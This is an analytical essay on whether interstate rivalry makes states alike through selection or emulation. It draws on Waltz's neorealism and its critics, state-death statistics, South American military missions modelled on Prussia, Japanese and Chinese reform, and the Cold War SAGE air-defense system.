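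Yet the institutions outlasted the rivalry that had spread them. The Han dynasty, which ruled for most of the next four centuries, took over much of Qin's administration, and *Economic Institutions in the Qin and Han Dynasties* (2026) traces the foundations of both empires to Shang Yang's reforms. Household registers and appointed county magistrates remained in use long afterwards. They were also useful for collecting taxes and keeping order in peacetime, and a new dynasty could take them over more easily than build something else. Their survival didn't guarantee China a lasting lead, however. Broadstreet's *Why War Didn't Make the Chinese State* points out that anyone comparing Qin with the Europe of its day would have expected the modern state to arise in the East.

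The first Han emperor gave more than half of his territory to kings, most of whom were soon his own relatives, and governed only the rest through officials. Seven of these kings rebelled in 154 BCE, and after defeating them the emperors gradually brought the kingdoms under central control. The Xiongnu, a confederation on the northern steppe, were a serious danger throughout this period, but the revolt was the immediate reason for the change. Like the new rulers of Wei three centuries earlier, the Han emperors turned to appointed officials after seeing how dangerous great lords with their own land and armies could be.

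## What did Kenneth Waltz claim about selection and imitation among states?

Qin's victory ended the rivalry among the Chinese states. Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013), an American political scientist, wanted to explain rivalries that last for centuries without a winner. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that states in such rivalries repeatedly balance one another's power and tend to become alike.

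*Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer, 2009) summarizes the two assumptions Waltz's argument starts from. The first is that states are the main actors in international politics and no authority stands above them, a condition called anarchy. The second is that their primary aim is to survive, meaning to keep their sovereignty. A state in danger therefore can't count on rescue and has to provide for its own safety, which Waltz called self-help. Two governments may both profit from a trade agreement, for example, but each has to consider whether the other will profit more and spend the difference on its army. Waltz thought anarchy explained why international politics had changed so little over the centuries, although states had changed a great deal.

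### States as firms in a market

Waltz took his model from economics. A market arises because firms each pursue their own profit, and nobody has to plan it. Once it exists, it limits what every firm in it can do. Suppose three bakeries sell bread at £2 a loaf, and one buys an oven that lets it charge £1.60. The other two can buy the same oven, cut their costs another way, or lose customers until they close. After a few years all the surviving bakeries will sell cheaper bread, and an economist can predict this without knowing anything about the bakers.

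The economist's explanation works even if the first baker bought the oven by mistake. Waltz wrote that some competitors do better than others "whether through intelligence, skill, hard work, or dumb luck". Among states, he argued, "those who conform to accepted and successful practices more often rise to the top", while the others "fall by the wayside".

Waltz named two processes that make states alike, competition and socialization. Competition makes them alike through success and failure. His main example was the Prussian general staff, the trained officers who planned Prussia's campaigns. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other major continental powers and Japan set up similar staffs.

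Socialization works through the pressure group members put on one another to behave as the group does. Waltz's example was the early Soviet Union. Trotsky, its first foreign minister, expected to issue a few revolutionary proclamations and then close the ministry. By 1922 Soviet diplomats were attending an international conference at Genoa and signing a treaty with Germany, much as any other government's diplomats would. Waltz considered cases like this good tests of his theory, because the Bolsheviks conformed to a practice they would have preferred to reject.

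Waltz used "competition" to cover both selection and emulation. In the bakery example, the shop that closes is a case of selection and the shop that buys the oven is a case of emulation. An economist who only wants to predict the price of bread can ignore the difference, but predicting whether a practice will spread, and how fast, requires knowing which of the two is the main cause.

### Allies instead of imitation

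States can also answer a rival's strength without copying it. For Waltz, internal balancing includes building up an army or devising a cleverer strategy, and external balancing includes finding allies or weakening the enemy's alliance. He advised against "bandwagoning", which Mearsheimer explains as joining a dangerous state in return for the smaller share of its conquests. A state that does this helps its rival become strong enough to threaten it later.

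Waltz expected balancing to stop any state that tried to dominate the rest. "In international politics," he wrote, "success leads to failure", because other states combine against whoever accumulates too much power. Qin is the obvious exception, since its rivals seldom managed to combine. Waltz's prediction that states will balance partly weakens his prediction that they will become alike, because a threatened state can keep an old-fashioned army for longer if it can usually find allies.

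How far a state can rely on allies depends on the number of great powers. Waltz (2000) wrote that when there are several, states depend on both their own efforts and the alliances they may make. When there are only two, no ally is strong enough to make up for weakness at home. Waltz's example in 1979 was China, which joined the Soviet side and later left it without greatly changing the balance between the two superpowers. On this reasoning, pressure to reform at home should be strongest on two great powers that face each other.

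Britain and the United States did not adopt the Prussian staff system at the time. Waltz explained that they stood outside the immediate arena of competition. This is plausible for two countries protected by the sea, but a defender of the theory could say the same of almost any state that fails to imitate its rivals. To test the theory fairly, a researcher would have to decide which states are in the arena before checking which of them copied their rivals.

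### A theory that doesn't need sensible governments

Waltz thought his theory could describe the range of likely outcomes in a system, such as the return of a balance of power after a state upsets it, and show why some systems are more stable than others. He did not claim to predict what any particular state will do. Explaining why a government started a war in a given year would require a separate theory of foreign policy that took account of domestic politics, and Waltz doubted that anyone could build one.

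He also refused to assume that states are rational. "The theory requires no assumptions of rationality," he wrote, and at a conference in his honour in 2008 he admitted that he didn't like the word. Mearsheimer, a prominent realist (realists explain international politics mainly by power), calls a state rational if it thinks intelligently about how others will react and weighs the costs, risks and long-term effects of its choices. A rational state can still guess wrong, because rivals hide their strength and their aims. But Waltz thought great powers often acted foolishly. Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all tried to dominate their regions, which was foolish according to his theory.

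Mearsheimer argues that this creates three problems. A theory that can't explain how great powers behave leaves out a large part of international politics. It is also unlikely to predict outcomes well, because outcomes depend largely on what the great powers do. And a world with many reckless states should be more competitive than the fairly calm one Waltz described, in which aggression rarely benefits the aggressor because threatened states balance against it. He concludes that the theory is better as a guide to how states should behave than as an account of how they do.

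The objection about outcomes leaves out a condition. Waltz's theory can do without rational states only if the system reliably removes or corrects the ones that behave badly. An insurance company can predict roughly how many of its 100,000 drivers will crash this year, without knowing which ones, because it has so many drivers. The economist in the bakery example can make a similar prediction because bad bakeries close. There have seldom been more than eight great powers at once, which is too few for the mistakes of one government to average out.

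Several of Waltz's followers have added domestic politics to his theory. According to Mearsheimer, Barry Posen holds that states act strategically when their survival is seriously threatened, but that in calmer times the organizational interests of their armed forces prevail. Jack Snyder thinks selfish interest groups can usually win support for bad policies where a few such groups share power, but have more trouble doing so in democracies. If Posen is right, new military practices that spread in calm periods are weak evidence of what competition requires, since the armed forces may have wanted them for their own reasons.

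### Does selection remove states fast enough?

Selection can spread a practice only if states differ in it, each state keeps its own version long enough for war to test it, and states that have the practice survive more often because of it.

Selection depends on differences between states, and imitation reduces them. If every government copies a successful army within ten years, a war in the twentieth year can't favor the states that have it, because they all do. Selection also requires traits to last. Prussia's war commissariat lasted for generations, but Mexico's income tax lasted two years, which was too short for selection to affect it.

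Practices can also outlive the state that used them. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, define state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy, so a state can die while its tax collectors go on working for the conqueror. *Before Colonization*, an Asian Review of Books review of a book by Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths, reports that a great many states, including Fiji, Korea and Cambodia, died but were later "resurrected", usually when colonial rule ended.

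The link between good institutions and survival is weaker than Waltz's analogy suggests. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that international relations scholars had often assumed that states want to survive but had not systematically studied how often they die. She argued that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are the most vulnerable. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and gain an advantage, and neither can convincingly promise to leave it alone. A state can therefore die because of its location, even if it is well governed.

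Poland shows how hard it is to separate the two. Its nobles had kept the crown weak for centuries, so its destruction looks like a result of its failure to reform. But it also lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria. In 1791 its parliament adopted a constitution that strengthened the central government. Russia invaded the following year, and Russia and Prussia took much of its remaining territory in 1793. Reform seems to have hastened the attack, because Poland's neighbours preferred it weak.

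Even where selection favours a practice, it may work very slowly. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of study notes on Fazal's article, lists 50 deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 2003, most of them violent. The notes are a weak source for this figure, but the conclusion would hold even if the true number were a third higher. They also date the end of violent state death to 1945. This is slightly too strong, since North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975, but Fazal also describes the disappearance of states since 1945 as rare in *State Death*.

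The 202 states did not all exist at once, so the yearly risk is the number of deaths divided by "state-years", the average number of states multiplied by the number of years. If 45 of the 50 deaths came in the 130 years up to 1945, when about 50 states existed at a time, the risk was 45 ÷ 6,500, or about 0.7 per cent a year. If the other five came in the next 58 years, among an average of 140 states, the risk was then about 0.06 per cent a year, less than a tenth as high. The average numbers of states are rough guesses. With 80 states before 1945, the earlier risk would be about 0.4 per cent, and with 35 it would be about 1 per cent.

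Suppose that ten of 100 states have a better tax system. None of these ten dies, the other 90 die at the yearly risk just estimated, no state copies another, and no new states appear. Half of the surviving states will have the better system when only ten of the other 90 remain. The number of years this takes is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, divided by the yearly risk. The table also includes figures for early China and early modern Europe, calculated from the number of states at the start and end of each period.

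| Period | States lost | Loss per year | Years to spread from 10% to 50% of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 770–481 BCE | 126 of 148 | 0.7% | about 330 |
| Europe, 1490–1790 | 48 of 263 (net) | 0.07% | about 3,300 |
| World, 1816–1945 | 45 (assumed) | 0.7% | about 320 |
| World, 1946–2003 | 5 (assumed) | 0.06% | about 3,600 |

The Chinese rate is probably too high, because the 148 recorded states may not all have existed together. The European rate understates deaths, because new states replaced some of those that disappeared. But the assumptions about the tax system make selection look faster than it would be, since some of the states that die will have the better system. Even with those assumptions, elimination alone would take about three centuries at the faster rates. At the rate since 1945, a practice that began to spread in the Bronze Age would only now have reached half of all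 states.

Two qualifications make selection look somewhat stronger. First, the table counts states, so if the ten reformers are large and absorb their neighbours, most people could live under the better system long before most states have it. Second, lists that concentrate on Europe leave out many states that colonial powers conquered. Butcher and Griffiths find that the number of states was already falling from 1816–20, when their data begin, and some states they count were short-lived, such as Herat (1829–1863) and Dagestan (1834–1859). Rulers in nineteenth-century Asia and Africa probably faced a much higher risk than 0.7 per cent a year.

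The risk could also rise again. Fazal attributes much of the pattern to changing norms about conquest, and governments can stop observing a norm. But a forecaster who relies on selection today has to explain why states would start to disappear at a rate not seen for 80 years.

### Pressure short of destruction

Waltz knew that states rarely die. He noted that many firms do, and said he would bet on states, rather than companies such as Ford and IBM, still being around in 100 years. His list of states included the Soviet Union, which broke up 12 years later, but his general point was sound. Because states rarely die, his theory can't depend mainly on their elimination.

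Waltz and his followers, known as neorealists, can reply that rivalry punishes states without destroying them. He wrote that states which help themselves less effectively than others "will fail to prosper, will lay themselves open to dangers, will suffer". Fear of this is often enough to change policy. France survived its defeat by Prussia but lost Alsace and part of Lorraine, and it adopted universal military service the following year. Such pressure can affect every state in a region at once, and a government can respond within a few years, even if none of its neighbours has disappeared.

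The reply is convincing, but it makes Waltz's indifference to rationality harder to defend. A badly managed bakery closes whether or not its owner understands why, but a government that survives defeat has to work out what went wrong. It may blame a general when the fault lay in the tax system, or copy the winner's uniforms instead of its railways. If defeated states usually survive, the theory works only if governments learn fairly well from defeat, which is close to the assumption of rationality that Waltz said he did not need.

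In *Social Theory of International Politics*, Wendt distinguishes natural selection, in which states are eliminated, from cultural selection, in which practices and ideas spread through imitation and social learning. He thinks natural selection matters little when states recognize one another's right to exist. He describes three "cultures" of anarchy, in which states see one another as enemies, rivals or friends. Enemies try to destroy each other, whereas rivals may fight over territory but accept each other's survival. All three cultures lack an authority above states, so anarchy alone doesn't determine how dangerous it is for a state to fall behind.

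Cultural selection also depends on what governments regard as success. A state might copy the army of a country that wins its wars, or it might copy a country it admires or whose approval it wants. Wendt's approach therefore doesn't imply that the practices that spread are the ones that work best. Cultural selection also requires contact between states, and Wendt mentions Albania and Burma as countries that interacted very little with others.

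Fear also depends on how a government judges danger. In *Dueling Realisms* (1997), Brooks argued that neorealists assume states plan for every possible attack, while other realists assume they plan for probable ones. Suppose a fortress would cost Marn £10 million a year and reliably prevent an invasion by Osk that would do £500 million of damage. If the chance of invasion is 1 per cent a year, the fortress prevents an average of £5 million of damage a year, which is less than it costs. At 4 per cent it prevents £20 million and is worth building. A council that plans for probable attacks would build it only at the higher risk, while one that plans for the worst would build it in either case.

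Neorealists give three reasons for worst-case planning. War can destroy a state, a neighbour's intentions may change without warning, and only a state's own defences offer real assurance against attack. Brooks replies that a rational government could accept all three and still take some risk where an attack is unlikely, since defence is expensive. He concludes that Waltz's theory depends mainly on the assumption of constant fear rather than on anarchy. Without that assumption, there is no reason to expect states to always balance or keep up with their rivals' armies.

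The two assumptions lead to different predictions when defence competes with the economy. Worst-case planners put military readiness first whenever the two conflict, even if this makes them poorer later. Governments that weigh probabilities will sometimes accept a weaker army now for a stronger economy later, as Brooks says Britain did in the mid-1930s. The Soviet Union gave priority to military readiness until the mid-1980s and to its economy at the end of the decade. No authority existed above states in either period, so anarchy can't explain why Soviet leaders changed their priorities.

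## Do states copy their successful rivals?

Waltz expected states to copy the practices that win wars. João Resende-Santos (2007), in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, examined this expectation in Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which all set out to copy European armies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He adds to Waltz's theory that how soon and how much a state copies depends on how threatened it is.

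South America suits this question well. All three countries had admired the French army until Prussia defeated it in 1870–71. They had little reason to fear Prussia, so if danger made them copy its army, the danger came mostly from one another.

### Three armies and their neighbours

Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009) reproduces a book review by the historian Andrew Kirkendall, who considers the book's main achievement to be its evidence of mutual fear among Argentina, Brazil and Chile. All three had recently won wars, Chile against Peru and Bolivia, and Argentina and Brazil against Paraguay. But the fighting had exposed how badly their armies needed reform, and the land they gained made their neighbours more hostile. Chile began looking for help before its war was over because it feared an imminent war with Argentina.

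Resende-Santos's chapter *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914* describes a "root and branch" reform of Chile's military that covered weapons, conscription, officer training and the general staff. Argentina kept its old army for about a decade after Chile's reform began. A lack of money does not explain the delay, since Argentina was one of the richest countries in the world, as he notes in *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930*. In 1896 Argentina's war minister warned that "it is no longer possible to improvise armies as in the past", and in 1899 the country hired German officers to teach at its war academy.

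Brazil was the slowest, although its first two presidents after 1889 were soldiers who knew how weak the army was. Kirkendall explains that civilians had long distrusted the military, and that the national government was too weak to impose compulsory service on the state governments. Brazil passed a conscription law in 1908 but did not apply it until 1916.

Other South American countries also copied European militaries. *Síntesis y perspectiva de los estudios de transferencias militares europeas en Suramérica* (Camacho Arango 2011) brings together research on eight of them. The last column of the table counts years from Prussia's victory in 1871.

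| Country | First full mission | Instructors from | Size | Years after 1871 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 1895 | Germany | more than 30 officers | 24 |
| Peru | 1896 | France | at most 9 | 25 |
| Argentina | 1899 | Germany | 5 officers | 28 |
| Ecuador | 1900 | Chile | 13 over several missions | 29 |
| Colombia | 1907 | Chile | 2 or 3 officers | 36 |
| Bolivia | 1911 | Germany | 18, mostly sergeants | 40 |
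| Brazil | 1919 | France | 36 officers | 48 |

The eighth country, Venezuela, asked for German officers and got Berlin's approval, then cancelled the request because it had no money.

Camacho Arango agrees that tense borders mattered but gives civil war nearly as much weight. After its war with Peru and Bolivia, Chile hired one German captain, Emil Körner, who arrived in 1885 to teach tactics, military history and map-making. In the civil war of 1891 Körner joined the rebels, who won, and he became chief of the general staff. The army had just expelled its loyalist officers, so few people were left to oppose him, and four years later he brought in the large German mission. Peru also called in foreign officers after irregular forces had beaten the government's troops. Fear of the neighbours may explain why these governments wanted better armies, but civil war seems to have made radical reform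 possible.

Threats are also easy to find after the fact, because South America had so many disputed borders that almost any year of reform would have coincided with a quarrel somewhere. *Los oficiales del Ejército Argentino que se capacitaron en Alemania* gives the year of departure for 190 Argentine officers who trained in Germany before the First World War. Only 14 left before 1906, by which time Argentina and Chile had settled their border dispute. The later surge coincided with tension between Argentina and Brazil, so it still fits Resende-Santos's explanation, but with Brazil rather than Chile as the threat.

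Scholars disagree about how much Chile copied from Germany. The historians William Sater and Holger Herwig argue in *The Grand Illusion* (1999) that it adopted only the most superficial aspects of the German military ethos. They found a large army that looked Prussian but was ill-fed and badly equipped, and German instructors who made money from arms sales and land deals. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a country can copy a conscription law and a staff college without getting an army that fights like Prussia's. Chile fought no major foreign war afterwards, so nobody can say how well its new army would have done.

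### Why Japan copied and China could not

Brazil wanted a stronger army but couldn't make its constituent states supply the conscripts. Jeffrey Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, offers a theory of this kind of difficulty. Danger from abroad gives a state a reason to copy the leading powers or to counter them with something new, but its response depends on its power to extract money and men from its own society. That power depends on its institutions, nationalism and ideology. A threatened state with a lot of this power can copy on a large scale, while one with little may do hardly anything. A strong state that feels fairly safe has time to experiment.

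Japan and China are two of his six cases. In 1868, after foreign warships had forced Japan to open its ports, rebels overthrew the shogun in the emperor's name. The new government had few troops of its own, and hereditary lords still ran most of the country. In 1871 it abolished their domains and appointed governors instead. Two years later it introduced conscription and a cash tax of 3 per cent on the value of land. This gave it money and soldiers to reorganize. It modelled its navy on Britain's and its army at first on France's, even hiring a new French mission in 1872, after France's defeat. In 1878 it set up a Prussian-style general staff. Samurai who had lost their privileges rebelled in 1877, and an army of conscripts defeated them.

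China's Qing dynasty had at least as much reason to reform. British and French troops had occupied Beijing in 1860, and the Taiping rebellion had killed at least 20 million people. From the 1860s Chinese officials built arsenals and shipyards and bought modern warships from Europe. But provincial governors had raised their own armies against the rebels, paid for them with a tax on goods in transit, and kept much of this power afterwards. When China went to war with Japan in 1894, the northern fleet fought with little help from the other regional fleets. China lost Taiwan and had to pay a large indemnity. The Qing then built a new army with foreign instructors, and in 1911 units of that army started the revolution that overthrew the dynasty.

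The contrast supports Taliaferro but also raises a difficulty for him. Japan in 1867 was divided among lords with their own troops and taxes, so it also had little extractive power. It gained that power through the reforms that extractive power is supposed to explain, and it could begin them because a short civil war had put new people in charge. Nationalism may explain some of the difference. Japan's reformers could appeal to an ancient native dynasty, whereas the Qing emperors were Manchus, whom many Chinese regarded as foreign conquerors.

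More recent experience in Russia also suggests that danger isn't enough. In *From Offsetting to Emulation*, Augusto Dall'Agnol (2022) asks why Russia's military reform of 2008 succeeded when those of 1992, 1997 and 2003 had not fundamentally changed the armed forces. He argues that a large reform needs several conditions at once, including resources and an event that has shown the existing forces to be ineffective. The 2008 reform followed a war with Georgia that Russia won even though its army performed poorly, so Russia, like Chile, learned from a victory.

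### The cost of an aircraft carrier

Taliaferro's theory concerns what a state can get out of its society, while Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) looks at what a state needs to adopt each innovation. His adoption-capacity theory holds that a state needs enough money to buy or build the new equipment, and armed forces that can reorganize to use it. He thinks forces reorganize more easily if they spend money on experiments, define their purpose broadly and haven't had generations to settle into their habits. Rich powers benefit when an innovation is mainly expensive, but the strongest powers can be at a disadvantage when it mainly requires reorganization, because they have the most people whose careers depend on the old way of fighting.

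Carriers are expensive and disruptive. The first ship of the newest American class cost about $13 billion, not counting its aircraft and escorts. Crews need years to learn to launch and recover aircraft on a short, moving runway, including at night. Carriers also upset the ranking of officers in a navy that had promoted men for commanding battleships. A 1926 American law reserved command of carriers for aviators, and William Halsey, later a famous admiral, learned to fly at 52 so that he could command one. Britain invented the carrier, but its air force controlled naval aircraft from 1918 until the late 1930s, and its navy fell behind in aircraft and experienced pilots.

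The value of aircraft carriers was plain by 1942, when two fleets fought the Battle of the Coral Sea without sighting each other. Yet only about 15 states have ever operated a carrier with fixed-wing aircraft. That is about 8 per cent of today's states, or 10 per cent of those with a coast. Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Argentina and Brazil bought carriers from abroad and later gave them up.

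The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of Horowitz's book explains that innovations often spread along an S-shaped curve, in which a few users adopt early, many then rush to follow, and stragglers come last. Aircraft carriers never had that rush. Horowitz's other cases include suicide bombing, which costs very little but requires an armed group to change how it recruits and thinks about its members. Some long-established groups, such as the Basque organization ETA, never adopted it.

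The Soviet Union could afford to build a carrier comparable to the American ones but didn't. Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, another review, uses this example to distinguish a state's desire to respond to an innovation from its ability to do so, and attributes the failure partly to the organizational demands of running a dominant navy. But the Soviet navy built submarines and missile-carrying bombers to sink American carriers. These were a cheaper way to counter the same threat, and arguably a sensible one for a land power. If a state has another way to respond, its failure to copy doesn't prove that it couldn't.

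### Electricity and the slow spread of general technologies

A navy either has an aircraft carrier or doesn't, but armed forces used electricity in so many ways that there was no single practice to copy. Ding and Dafoe (2023), who study electricity in *Engines of power*, call it a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and delivers its full benefit only after people have changed other things to suit it.

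They expect such technologies to affect armed forces broadly, late and partly through the civilian economy. Electricity brought searchlights, telephones, wireless telegraphy and systems for aiming a battleship's guns, rather than the army-destroying rays that people predicted in the 1890s. Electrified factories also made it possible to mass-produce weapons. All of this took decades. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but did not fully integrate it until 15 years later, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

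Armed forces also depended on civilian industry for skilled people. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Russia's army sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidised manufacturers. In 1904 its forces jammed Japanese radio signals. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical components. At Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans took about 100,000 Russian prisoners. One of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders sent by radio.

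Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects, so its failure with electricity could simply reflect general backwardness. Ding and Dafoe therefore compare submarines, a narrower technology from the same period. Russia began the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, some as good as any abroad. One class sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic, where British submarines sank 15. The gap with Britain was smaller than in electrification, which suggests that the breadth of the technology mattered. The comparison is rough, though, because a small group of experts can run a few submarines, while a telephone network has to reach a whole army.

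Applying this to AI, Ding and Dafoe expected the main effects to come through communications, decision support, intelligence and logistics more than weapons. They thought the advantage would go to armed forces that can draw on many ordinary AI engineers rather than a few star researchers. Horowitz, by contrast, suggested in 2018 that commercially driven AI might spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak powers. Ding and Dafoe also calculated that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, the main effects might not come until around the 2050s.

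That date depends heavily on using electricity as the comparison. The first commercial microprocessor appeared in 1971, and American productivity surged in the mid-1990s, about 25 years later. The same interval would put the main effects of AI in the late 2030s. AI also runs on computers that governments already own, whereas factories had to replace their machinery and layout to benefit from electric motors.

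Later work on AI suggests both fast and slow adoption. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), found that nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by August 2024, a faster start than personal computers or the internet had. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor still expect adjustment to take decades, because organizations change slowly even when their members have new tools. Both could be right, since individuals can start using a technology well before their institutions change. Ding and Dafoe similarly do not count the purchase of one dynamo as successful adoption.

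### Copying for prestige

Some sociologists doubt that states usually copy their rivals in order to fight better. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organizations which cannot easily measure their own results tend to copy others that look successful or proper, whether or not copying improves their work. Armies are a plausible example, since most of them seldom fight. Theo Farrell applied this idea to Ireland, where guerrillas had fought Britain to a settlement in 1921. The new state nevertheless built a small conventional army modeled on Britain's, though it could hardly have stopped a British invasion. Farrell attributed this to officers' shared idea of what a proper army looks like.

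Thailand's aircraft carrier, which entered service in 1997, is probably another case. Thailand faced no obvious threat that required one, and the ship lost its last jump jets within a decade.

Prestige and competition are easier to tell apart in a country that admired one army while another was winning, and Chile comes close to this. According to Camacho Arango, the German envoy in Santiago reported that Chileans preferred France because it was republican, Catholic and Latin, and because educated people knew a little French. They hired Germans anyway, which is hard to explain by general cultural admiration. Colombia's choice looks more like prestige. It hired Chilean officers in 1907 partly because a military parade in Santiago had impressed its envoy two years earlier, although Chile's reformed army had never fought a foreign enemy.

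Alarcón (2015), in *‚Referenzgesellschaft‘ als semantisches Konstrukt*, shows that Chile modelled the reforms of both its army and its schools almost exclusively on Germany. The school reforms could be a sign that Germany had become a model for everything modern, not just for war. But many people at the time credited Prussia's schoolmasters with its victory over Austria in 1866, so a government worried about war might have copied the schools too.

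Germany's defeat in 1918 provides another test of whether states copy the winner. Brazil hired a French mission under Maurice Gamelin, while Argentina and Chile continued to employ German officers on individual contracts. Competition alone would have favoured France, but prestige isn't needed to explain why Argentina and Chile stayed with Germany. Their senior officers had trained there, knew the German manuals and had bought German guns, so changing would have been expensive.

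The best evidence of why governments copy their rivals would be records of what they did when a copied practice performed badly, because a government that wanted to win should drop it, but one that wanted respect could keep it as long as others still admired it. On present evidence, danger explains fairly well when South American governments wanted reform, and admiration explains some of the forms that reform took.

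### How fast, how fully and how many?

The seven South American countries in the table took between 24 and 48 years after Prussia's victory to bring in a full mission, with a median of 29. A frightened neighbour could move much faster, as France did when it introduced universal service in 1872. At the other extreme, China commissioned its first aircraft carrier in 2012, 70 years after the Battle of the Coral Sea. Emulation is therefore usually much faster than selection, which would need centuries, but a state can fall a generation behind its rivals without having ruled out copying them.

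Few of these states copied a foreign model in full. Camacho Arango found that most South American armies combined ideas and weapons from several European countries instead of following one. Governments readily accepted instructors, manuals and rifles, which cost little and threatened few people. They were slower to adopt conscription, which required them to register the population and overrule local leaders. Changes like conscription are more relevant to forecasts about automating the work of officials and commanders.

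The share of states that never adopt a military innovation varies greatly. By 1940, all of South America's ten republics except Venezuela had hosted a foreign military mission. In contrast, more than nine in ten states have never adopted aircraft carriers. They relied on allies, submarines or shore-based aircraft, or had no enemy with a large fleet, and hardly any disappeared as a result. Brazil, the slowest adopter of the three states Resende-Santos studied, did not lose territory to Argentina while it delayed. Bolivia hired German officers eight years before Brazil hired French ones, and later put Hans Kundt, the major who had led the German mission, in command of its army. Under him, it suffered disastrous defeats against Paraguay, a smaller and poorer country, in the Chaco War of 1932–35.

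## How far did Cold War rivalry automate command and administration?

Before the Cold War, rulers who wanted a better army or administration had to find different people, such as salaried commissaries instead of nobles, or German instructors instead of French ones. The Cold War was the first great rivalry in which they could also use computers. Waltz's reasoning about rivalries between two great powers implies that it should also have put unusually strong pressure on the United States and the Soviet Union to reform at home. If rivalry compels states to hand decisions to machines, the Cold War should show some sign of it. The test is imperfect because computers were crude, and people may have kept some decisions only because no machine could make them.

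### From radar to interceptor

In September 1949 an American weather plane collected radioactive dust east of the Soviet Union, evidence that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. American intelligence had thought they were still about three years away from one, according to a history published by Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up to work on air defense. The Soviets also had bombers that could reach the United States over the Arctic. George Valley, an MIT physicist, visited a radar station and found equipment left over from the Second World War and operators with hardly any training. A committee he later chaired worked out that a bomber could fly high for most of its journey and then fly under the radar beams for the last tenth. Catching it would require many radars placed close together and a computer to combine their reports while the bomber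 was still in the air.

The result was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Radars sent their detections over telephone lines to a direction centre, a four-storey concrete blockhouse with two huge computers, one of them a spare. The computer combined successive detections into a track showing each aircraft's position and heading. Operators followed the tracks on screens and, as the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* describes, used a light gun to pick out an aircraft and give it an identification number. Other operators decided whether an unidentified track was hostile. If it was, a weapons director chose between fighters and a missile and passed the target to an intercept director. The intercept director supervised as the computer calculated a course and radioed it to the fighter's cockpit, but the pilot had to attack the bomber himself.

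The machine gave people information about what was in the sky, and once they had committed a weapon, it did much of the steering. In *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998), the transcript of a public lecture, the engineer Les Earnest recalled that a launch always needed decisions at two levels, by the weapons director and the intercept director. The historian Paul Edwards added that the designers had considered automatic launch.

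Even without it, automation introduced its own risks. Earnest led the team that checked whether Bomarc, an anti-aircraft missile under SAGE's control, was safe enough to carry a nuclear warhead. Each launch site had a main telephone line and a backup. If both failed, the equipment amplified the noise on the backup line into a random stream of digits, and the team calculated that a firing command would turn up by chance in a little over two minutes. A launch also required a direction, speed and altitude, which were very unlikely to turn up in time, so the missile would rise into its firing position and then abort. By Earnest's account, one missile did this in suburban Washington two weeks after he reported the fault.

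In December 1955 the Air Force planned to have 46 direction centres by 1961, at a total cost of $1.161 billion. It got 22, according to Volmar's *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (2019). The first opened in New Jersey in July 1958 and the last in Ontario in 1963, by which time the Air Force had closed five others, none of them more than four years old. The Computer History Museum (2017) puts the total cost at $8 billion in 1964 dollars, Volmar cites an estimate of $11 billion, and Edwards gives only a range of $4 billion to $12 billion.

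The Soviet Union had meanwhile invested in missiles instead of large bomber fleets. SAGE could not stop missiles, and its above-ground blockhouses were easy targets for them. The Air Force planned to bury a new generation of centres hundreds of feet down, but it suspended the programme in late 1959 with only one hole under way. Earnest said Air Defense Command officers had also wanted good living conditions, so they put many of the centres on the bomber force's comfortable bases. These bases were among the first places the Soviets would attack. Six centres nevertheless kept running until 1983.

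### What SAGE was for

Work on the computer began before the threat emerged, so this seems to be only partly a case of adaptation under threat, with an expensive mistake about what the threat would be. Jay Forrester's group at MIT had been developing the computer, called Whirlwind, for the Navy to control a flight simulator. It cost about ten times as much as most other computer projects of the time, and the Navy was losing interest. Forrester began looking for other uses and sponsors, and by 1948 his group had drawn up a 15-year, $2 billion plan for computers in military operations. The Soviet test came just as the Navy was about to cut his budget by some 90 per cent, and Valley's committee needed a fast computer.

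The Air Force was not eager for SAGE. Its strategy was to destroy Soviet bombers before they took off, and generals who expected to strike first saw little need for an elaborate defence at home. According to Edwards, civilian scientists and engineers pushed the project through despite resistance at the top of the service. A rival plan would have kept the existing system of manual control and given its operators better calculating aids. In the Air Defense Command's official history, *The Birth of SAGE 1951-1958*, the chapter on the first three years is titled "The Automation Debate".

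In *The Closed World* (1996), Edwards argues that SAGE would not have worked in a war because an enemy could easily have jammed its radars, and that the Air Force had fudged the tests. When Earnest, in his first week at Lincoln Laboratory, asked a radar specialist what they did about jamming, the man replied, "Well, we shut down." But Edwards thinks SAGE succeeded in building up an industry, earning IBM about $500 million and training a large share of the country's programmers. He thinks it also worked as ideology, by "creating an impression of active defense" for people who felt helpless against nuclear weapons. In the opening chapter, *We Defend Every Place*, he argues that computers also served as metaphors, which encouraged American leaders to see world politics as a closed system that they could watch and control from the centre.

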